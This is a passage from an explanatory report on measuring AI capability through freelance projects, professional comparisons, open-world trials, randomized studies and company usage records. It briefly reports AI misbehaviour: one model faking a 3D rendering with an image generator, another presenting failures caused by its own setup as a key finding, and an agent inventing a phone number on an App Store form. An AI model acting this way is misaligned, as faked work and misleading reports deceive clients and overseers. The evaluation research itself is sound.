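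| Date | Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects | Success per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 69% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 83% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 92% |

This calculation simplifies real projects, which don't all have exactly ten requirements, and an agent that fails one requirement is more likely to fail others. But it shows how steady improvement on the parts of a job can produce a sudden rise in the share of jobs finished. It also suggests why a product can look nearly finished long before a client would pay for it.

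Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token. Nobody ran Manus with this setup, so we can't tell how much of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models themselves.

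Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the projects, only five more projects than Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1. Chance can't explain that 23-point gap, because the standard error of a difference this size is about 4 percentage points. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project.

Because human judging is slow, the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an agent that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. It adjusted this judge to match human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator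 to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. A judge can catch this only if it can operate the 3D software, a skill the agents themselves lack.

### Blind comparisons with professionals: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional office work. It includes 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or spreadsheet from a set of reference files. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

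For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from an AI system and a human expert. They could judge either one better or declare a tie. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

That figure is a little further from equality than it looks. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45%, so each would win or tie 55%. Also, any two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognize a model by its style. xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

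In the same month, the best AI systems matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks and on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. These freelance projects take longer, averaging 29 hours, and more often require design, video or 3D modeling. GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs in the instructions, whereas employees often have to work out what they are being asked to do. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval shows that AI can help with many kinds of work, but not whether it can take over whole projects.

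Repeating GDPval also takes about 2,000 hours of experts' time for each model, because each of the 220 tasks needs nine comparisons and each comparison takes over an hour. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. Given how the Remote Labor Index's automated judge behaved, these results are a better guide to which model is ahead than to how close that model is to a professional.

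### An employer's own tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on five categories of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

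The missing 35% included some of the hardest and most important parts of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't check the setup could have drawn a false conclusion from an otherwise competent report. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many examples of the group's style.

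Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step. It makes sense for an employer to stop testing what a system can already do, but results on the remaining tasks then understate how much of the work AI can handle. If evaluators always removed solved tasks, the results would show no automation until the last task was solved.

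In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. This is compatible with Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. A freelance brief contains enough information for an outsider to do the work, while a regular employee has to gather context and make more judgments alone.

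### Open-world evaluations

In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one task, or very few, that would take a person days or weeks. The agent usually works with live websites or real customers. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the records of what it did instead of relying on one score. For example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real money.

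Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. They overstate ability because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Training for a test can also reward habits that make a system less useful. For example, always guessing raises the score on a multiple-choice medical test but is dangerous in a system that advises doctors.

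Benchmarks understate an agent's ability when it fails for an incidental reason, such as a website's test for keeping out bots. A researcher can step in during a single trial, but not during hundreds of benchmark runs. Benchmarks also understate ability because they mostly consist of cheaper tasks. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and few evaluators could afford to repeat that hundreds of times.

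For their own case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, which included certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own computer and email account. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it for review in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

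People had to step in five times. Four were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was avoidable, because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

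A pass-or-fail score would have missed some of the most useful findings. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple accepted the app anyway, so passing a real institution's checks doesn't prove the work is good.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails four times out of five could still succeed on its first try. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection. The case does show that an agent could get through almost the whole process in early 2026. That was useful for Apple to know even without a measured success rate, because it might receive large numbers of automatically generated apps. Kapoor and colleagues informed the company four weeks before they published.

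The method is much worse at comparing models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. People can also disagree about what an experiment showed. Enthusiasts saw the C compiler as months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would have built. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state in advance what ability they are testing and to record every human intervention.

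### Code that passes the tests

In software, people can judge the same work that a benchmark scores automatically. A study METR published in March 2026 found that the people who maintain the software would not have accepted many of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests into their projects.

Tests check how a program behaves, but maintainers also care whether the next person can understand and change the code. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would merge 60% of those fixes, so 48% of its attempts are ready to use. If its successor passes 84% and maintainers would merge 80% of those, the usable share is 67%. The benchmark score rises by 4 points and the usable share by 19, so a nearly saturated benchmark can hide large improvements as well as exaggerate ability. Maintainers also reject some fixes written by people, so a fair comparison needs their acceptance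 rate for human work too.

FrontierCode 2.0 scores include this standard and still separate the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 32.4%.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can measure how much time AI saves people, which can't be seen in the finished product. The trial randomly selects when people may use AI, so differences in difficulty tend to even out between work done with access to AI and work done without it.

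METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

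A capable model can slow down an expert because checking its work takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues analyze a simple way of working with GDPval's models, in which the expert reviews the AI system's product and does the task alone if it isn't good enough. If the task takes the expert *H* hours, prompting and reviewing take *R* hours, and the product is usable with probability *q*, the expected time with one attempt is

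*R* + (1 − *q*)*H*.

AI saves time only if *q*, the chance that its output is usable, is greater than *R*/*H*, where *R* is the time spent instructing the model and reviewing its output and *H* is the time the task takes without AI. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to review, more than one output in seven must be usable. If 47.6% are usable, the expected time is 4.7 hours, a third less than without AI. But a developer who knows a project well might fix a bug in one hour and need half an hour to instruct a model and review its code. The model would then have to succeed half the time to break even, and at a 40% success rate the developer would take 10% longer on average. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, though it may contain something useful.

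By February 2026, METR had concluded from a follow-up study that more recent models do speed developers up materially. It also judged that this kind of trial had become unreliable, partly because AI had become so useful. Some developers declined to participate, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do the work without it.

If developers keep the tasks that AI would speed up most out of a trial, the measured effect will be too small. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. It would save 5 of 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

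Many developers also run several agents at once, so the times spent on individual tasks overlap and no longer add up to the hours worked. Suppose three tasks would take three hours each by hand, and three agents working in parallel finish them all in two hours. Measuring a single task shows a drop from three hours to two, but the developer has done nine hours of work in two. METR is looking into alternatives, including using coding agents' transcripts to estimate time saved.

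### Where real work and benchmarks part

The designs differ in how much they cost and how closely they resemble a job:

| Study | Realism | Size | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Real projects, but with complete briefs and no contact with clients | 240 projects | Up to $12,000 per model at $50 a project, plus about 140 hours of judging |
| GDPval | Professional tasks with all the context supplied | 220 tasks | About 2,000 hours of grading per model |
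| App Store case | A live service with its own reviewers | 1 task | About $1,000 and ten days |
| METR's 2025 trial | Developers' own projects | 16 people, 246 tasks | Slow, because people have to do every task |

The Remote Labor Index is the best of these for tracking progress, because evaluators can give the same projects to each new model and its sample is large enough to limit the role of chance. Only the randomized trial measures how AI affects a person's working time, but newer models may be in use by the time it ends. An open-world evaluation can give the earliest warning of a new ability.

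Real work and benchmarks largely agree about which models are better. Both the Remote Labor Index and the ECI put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. They agree much less about the size of the differences, as scores from Anthropic show:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | AA-Briefcase (business documents, share of criteria met) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
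| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 66.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 61.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 52.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 61.5% | 17.9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by only 2 points on OSWorld and 5 on AA-Briefcase, but it completes almost twice as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra is 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on OSWorld but completes nearly the same number of freelance projects. Four models are too few to establish how well either benchmark predicts real work, but the OSWorld scores alone would not have revealed the largest difference in the table.

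Time horizons also fit freelance work poorly. On the Remote Labor Index, the models tested in July did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could do hours of human work in minutes on some digital art and coding projects, but they failed at work that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game.

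## Records of everyday use, and whether progress can be separated from it

Trials on real work stay small because someone has to set up and judge every task. AI companies have a much larger source of evidence in the records of what their own employees ask agents to do each day. These tasks are real, but no researcher chose them or kept conditions the same from month to month.

### What the companies record

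OpenAI published two reports under the main title *Research acceleration* in 2026, the first on September 6, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", and the second on November 18. The November report estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them with no human intervention along the way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

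Success rates varied more by kind of work than by length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. That is a difference of 54 points, compared with 11 between the two length bands.

The remaining 75% were not all failures, though Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, describes them that way. They include tasks that an agent finished after as little as one correction from a researcher. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting assisted successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length.

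Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone who saw only the share of code written by AI might think that engineers had little left to do.

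Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need for them, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

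OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% covers all the work, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI has automated more of its research. If OpenAI's researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, agents finish 23% of all such tasks unaided. However, Anthropic's definition is looser in one respect, because it allows supervision and OpenAI's does not.

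### Why 3.1 agent workdays are not a threefold speed-up

OpenAI's September report also states that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported this as agents producing more than three days of research output for each day people worked.

OpenAI calculates the figure by adding up the hours that agents run and dividing by eight. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds a full workday to the total, and so do two agents that each spend four hours on the same bug. The figure can also understate output, because agents often do in minutes what takes a person hours. Running time therefore has no fixed relation to output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* takes the figure as a sign of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

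By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. The November report contains little sign that OpenAI's researchers were getting far more done than in August, as they would have been if research output had followed running time. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, that agent use and lines of code per contributor rose steeply while the number of experiments per researcher almost leveled off. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than running time is, though still an imperfect one, since a team can learn more from a few good experiments than from many careless ones.

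Even a true threefold speed-up in coding would not triple research. In a July note, METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work. If coding took up a share β of the time before AI and becomes *g* times as fast, the researcher's output rises by the factor

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily additional code can replace other work. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and nobody benefits from having more code than the other work can use. At σ = 2, a researcher can make up for less thinking by running many more experiments. At σ = 1 the formula has a limit, *g*^β. For a researcher who used to spend half the time coding, the results are:

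| Speed-up in coding | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

METR doesn't know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tries a range. At σ = 0, this researcher's output could at most double, however fast coding became. The model also leaves out computing power, which OpenAI lists as another constraint on progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

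A speed-up can also overstate the value gained. A researcher might use an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speed-up, but if the chart wasn't worth ten hours, the researcher would never have made it without AI, and the gain is worth less than nine hours of work. In a survey from May, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value by what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

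### What the records cannot hold fixed

Between March and October, OpenAI's models improved, but researchers also learned which tasks to give them, so the company warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of both, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn to delegate four monitoring tasks for every inference task, it rises to 68%, even though the model hasn't changed.

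Better models can also make the record look worse, because people start to trust them with harder work. Suppose a company's employees divide their delegated tasks as follows:

| | Share of tasks, year 1 | Share of tasks, year 2 | Success rate, year 1 | Success rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 80% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 80% | 10% | 30% |

The overall success rate is 42% in both years, though the agents have become much better at both kinds of task. The rate would have risen from 42% to 78% with the first year's mix of tasks, and from 18% to 42% with the second year's. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because the goods people buy change along with the prices, so they price a fixed basket. A company could also publish its success rates with the mix of tasks held constant. This would help with shifts between categories, but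 not with changes within a category, such as researchers picking the easier inference tasks.

The task lengths are also estimates, because agents did the tasks and nobody timed a person on them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort sessions by estimated human time and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The September analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of the outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded in half of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the success rates in the two reports don't form one series.

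Usage also changes for reasons unrelated to ability. In August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, the model it was about to release, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Spending is no more reliable as a measure of progress. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, but OpenAI says that a shift to more expensive models could explain some of the rise.

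### Naam's comparison

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam used these records to test forecasts based on time horizons. He had already explained in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), why he doubted that AI would soon set off an explosive cycle of self-improvement. In November, he estimated the 80% horizon of agents on work inside OpenAI and Google. He compared it with the horizon predicted from the same models' ECI scores, based on the past relationship between those scores and METR's horizons. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

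In a second comparison, Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, whoever made it. That is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google. These ratios imply that agents inside the two companies reached 80% success only on tasks that take people about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The choice of model alone makes the gap about four times as large as in the first comparison, so the first comparison is fairer.

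OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the next band is 5.7 hours. We can draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
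| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 80% horizon also hardly grew in seven months, which fits his finding that it rose much more slowly between June and October than forecast. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, which implies a doubling time of about five months, not far from the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. The 50% estimate is also more reliable because it lies near the measured bands, while estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks.

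Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. A forecaster who looks only at the 80% horizon will therefore see almost no progress, even though success on long tasks at least doubled in the same records.

### Whether the two horizons are the same quantity

Naam lists three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure to start from. But errors in the index are too small to explain the gap. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and had a horizon of about 40 hours, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.6 ECI points. To explain a factor of 33, or five doublings, the index would have to be wrong by about 23 points, which is more than the 19-point difference between those two models.

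The projection may still be too high for the second comparison. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as is typical of METR-style curves, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. That is less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours, but 40 times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which had METR redact the most informative evidence from an assessment of its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes that assessment to mean that AI is already speeding up research there considerably. But Anthropic's position doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own expected horizons. It could affect the second comparison, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months,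 a factor of 133 would correspond to a lead of about two years, and no index puts Anthropic anywhere near that far ahead.

The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is much more serious. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in another team's software, or to get a result the data don't support. If a share *f* of the tasks is impossible, an agent with success rate *p* on the others succeeds on (1 − *f*)*p* of the total. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the agent needs a success rate of 0.80/0.81, or 98.8%, on the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a typical slope (*B* = 0.6), this requirement shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 32, which is almost the entire gap. The 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.7.

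OpenAI or Google could test this explanation by looking at very short tasks. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, success should level off at about 80% even on tasks that take a person one minute. If agents succeed on nearly all such tasks, the explanation is wrong. Impossible tasks also can't fully explain the gap, because it is large at 50% success too, where 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures.

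Several other differences between the two measurements lengthen METR's horizons or shorten the companies'. METR times people new to the code, who take longer than those who know it. It gives agents complete instructions, while a researcher may type one line and expect the agent to work out the rest. Work that a colleague would send back for changes can pass METR's scoring scripts. When OpenAI's classifier puts some short tasks in the long bands and some long tasks in the short bands, success appears to depend less on length than it does, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

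A factor of 33 or 41 isn't unusual even between sets of benchmark tasks. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The same note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

So the two horizons are different quantities. METR estimates how hard a clear, feasible task can be before a system fails, while the companies' records show the task length at which employees' ordinary requests start to need help. A manager who wants to leave agents alone overnight should use the companies' figure, and Naam is right that forecasters have often used METR's instead. But the ratio between them doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. It can also change when employees write clearer instructions, so nobody should use it as a fixed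 rate for converting benchmark results to performance at work.

### The case against separating progress from use

Because so much of the gap may come from instructions, task choice and supervision, there may be no progress in "AI itself" to measure apart from its uses. Any capability is an ability to do something under some conditions. For example, a model needs a harness to click on anything, and even then its score varies with the effort setting.

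In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters and harnesses rather than to larger models. Whether that is progress in AI depends on whether one counts the tools as part of the system. The distinction needn't matter to customers, but it matters to forecasters because gains from better tools and gains from more training may run out at different times.

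In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between methods, such as large language models; applications, the products that developers build with those methods; and adoption, the decisions of people and organizations to use those products. Each moves at its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly for similar reasons, even if methods improve quickly.

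OpenAI trained better models and updated its agent software, Codex, during the same period that its researchers went from modest use of agents in January to running several at a time. The rise from 23% to 46% is the combined result of all three changes. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This measures how much the agents are worth to teams that have reorganized their work around them, and a team that had never used agents might not have given up anyone for the same models.

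Reorganizing work can matter more than improving the model. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey points out that today's jobs took shape before AI, and expects employers to rearrange them into sequences of tasks that suit it. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of the first nine but only 20% of the time on the tenth. It completes the job on 13% of attempts. If the employer gives the tenth step to a person who always gets it right, the success rate rises to 63% with the same agent. A test based on the old job would miss most of what the agent could contribute.

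The tasks people care about change as well. Test makers add to the problem because METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. In the example with routine and hard tasks, progress was 36 points with the old mix and 24 with the new one. Both numbers are correct, and we can't tell from the agents' records alone which mix to prefer.

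### What a fixed workplace can isolate

One number per model explains most of the variation in scores across dozens of benchmarks, and profiles of abilities can predict results on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The rankings of models on freelance work and on the ECI also largely agree. Capabilities are therefore more than fits between a model and particular conditions. Some of what developers improve clearly carries over to other conditions, whether it comes from one underlying ability or from broad training.

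Researchers can also change the model and keep everything else the same. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

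Participants in the pilot could not choose an easier task for the better model, and they did not have to estimate how long the work would take without AI. They also never had to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up trial. However, the result only compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps relative to working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work on which AI has improved fastest. The newer model might make much less difference on a task such as choosing a research direction.

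A fixed workplace doesn't yield one true share for the model, either. Suppose a team completes the following number of projects in a month:

| | Old way of working | New way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 11 |
| New model | 12 | 18 |

The new model adds 2 projects if the team keeps its old habits and 7 if it has already changed them. Changing the habits alone adds 1 project, and making both changes adds 8. Five of those 8 come from the combination, and any rule for assigning them to the model or the habits would be arbitrary.

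Critics of separation are right about those 5 projects, and right that a company which installs a new model and changes nothing else may see only the gain of 2. But both of the model's effects, 2 and 7, are real and measurable, and a company can use whichever fits its situation. Defenders of separation are right that one can compare models fairly without settling what AI is apart from its uses, but they go too far if they treat the result as a property of the model that will hold in any workplace.

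The best compromise for tracking progress is probably to repeat old work with new models. OpenAI could keep a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, with copies of the code from that time, and run each new model on them with the same agent software. Changes in delegation and habits would no longer affect the trend. The sample would still reflect what researchers thought worth delegating in March, and OpenAI would have to keep the finished code out of later models' training data. It would also have to replace the researcher who used to step in halfway through, or measure only the work that agents finish alone.

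## What scores can say about speed and future dates

Running new models on a fixed sample of old tasks would show which models are better. To find out whether progress is speeding up, we also have to compare the sizes of the gains, which requires a scale that does more than rank models.

### Order, size and speed

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. The clock times at which the runners finish form an interval scale, because 2:00 to 2:10 is as long as 3:00 to 3:10. A rate is a difference divided by the time it took, so it requires an interval scale, and so does acceleration, which compares two rates. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which clock times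 lack.

Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, and they score 90%, 95% and 97.5% on the same benchmark. We can express these results on three scales:

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 90 | 95 | 97.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Log-odds | 2.197 | 2.944 | 3.664 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tasks per mistake | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

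For the same models and answers, progress slows when measured in percentage points, stays almost steady in log-odds and speeds up in tasks per mistake. The right scale depends on the use. A user who checks every answer makes five fewer corrections per hundred tasks after switching from the first model to the second, and only 2.5 fewer after switching from the second to the third. If the user instead lets an agent work until its first mistake, the second model completes ten more tasks than the first, and the third completes another twenty.

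Some claims about speed depend only on how models rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If the best open-weight model reaches a score in June that the best closed model reached the previous October, it is eight months behind on any scale that ranks the models the same way. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models is a claim of this kind, though it can still change with the choice of tests.

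### Whether AI capability has an interval scale

A skeptic can argue that general AI capability has no interval scale. An evaluator has to infer the skill a test measures from the score, and then infer what people care about from that skill. Even if both connections are loose, the model with the higher score is probably better. But the evaluator can conclude that one model's gain was twice as large as another's only if both connections are almost exactly linear, and there is little reason to expect that.

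Of the two best-known trends, the ECI rises roughly in a straight line and time horizons grow exponentially, but much of this difference comes from the units. The best systems' time horizons grew by about 35 hours in the ten months to September 2026, and by little more than five hours in all the years before. Measured in doublings, they grew by 2.9 in those ten months and 6.5 in the preceding 32 months. The spacing of ECI scores comes from an assumed curve with the same basic shape for every benchmark, and benchmark makers also design their tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. A straight line on such an index may therefore reflect the tests as well as the models.

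One response is to use a unit that people understand, such as human time. An hour is the same length everywhere on the scale, but Nguyen and Fithian's results for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes showed that equal increases in time need not be equal increases in difficulty.

Progress can also be measured in money. An employer who records the dollars saved each month can work out exactly whether savings are growing faster. Revenue is easier to observe from outside, but it also depends on prices and competition. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd notes that revenue at the leading AI companies seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Todd also looks at the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips.

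Evaluators could also choose the scale on which equal differences in score predict equal changes in something outside the test, such as the odds that a client accepts the work. They would have to check that the relationship still holds for new models, because it may change.

These replies work, but only for narrower claims than people usually want to make. An employer can show that savings are accelerating, and METR can show that task lengths are doubling faster. Neither result shows that "capability" is accelerating unless we define capability as savings or task length.

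### Why a gap can shrink and grow at once

The choice of scale also affects comparisons between developers or countries. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues asked whether developers on a small budget will catch up with those at the frontier. In their model, the frontier developer's spending on training grows exponentially, while the small developer's stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the small developer's effective computation also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

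Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance when its developer trains it with effective computation *C*. If the two developers start from the same *C*₀ and their computation grows by factors of *b* and *a* per year, with *b* > *a* > 1, the gap after *t* years is

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it does not. The term "meek" comes from the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.

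Any metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up close to the same limit. Under mild conditions, a metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*). Taking the logarithm of *C* turns the two developers' exponential growth into straight lines with slopes log *b* and log *a*, and the ratio between the lines settles at log *b*/log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. If *b* is 4 and *a* is 2, the ratio settles at 2, so the gap settles at ln 2, about 0.69, and never closes.

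Closely related metrics can differ in whether they have a maximum. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and cares how often it is right, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to handle ever longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and task length has no maximum. The first engineer will notice less and less difference between frontier models and cheap ones, while the second will keep benefiting from frontier models.

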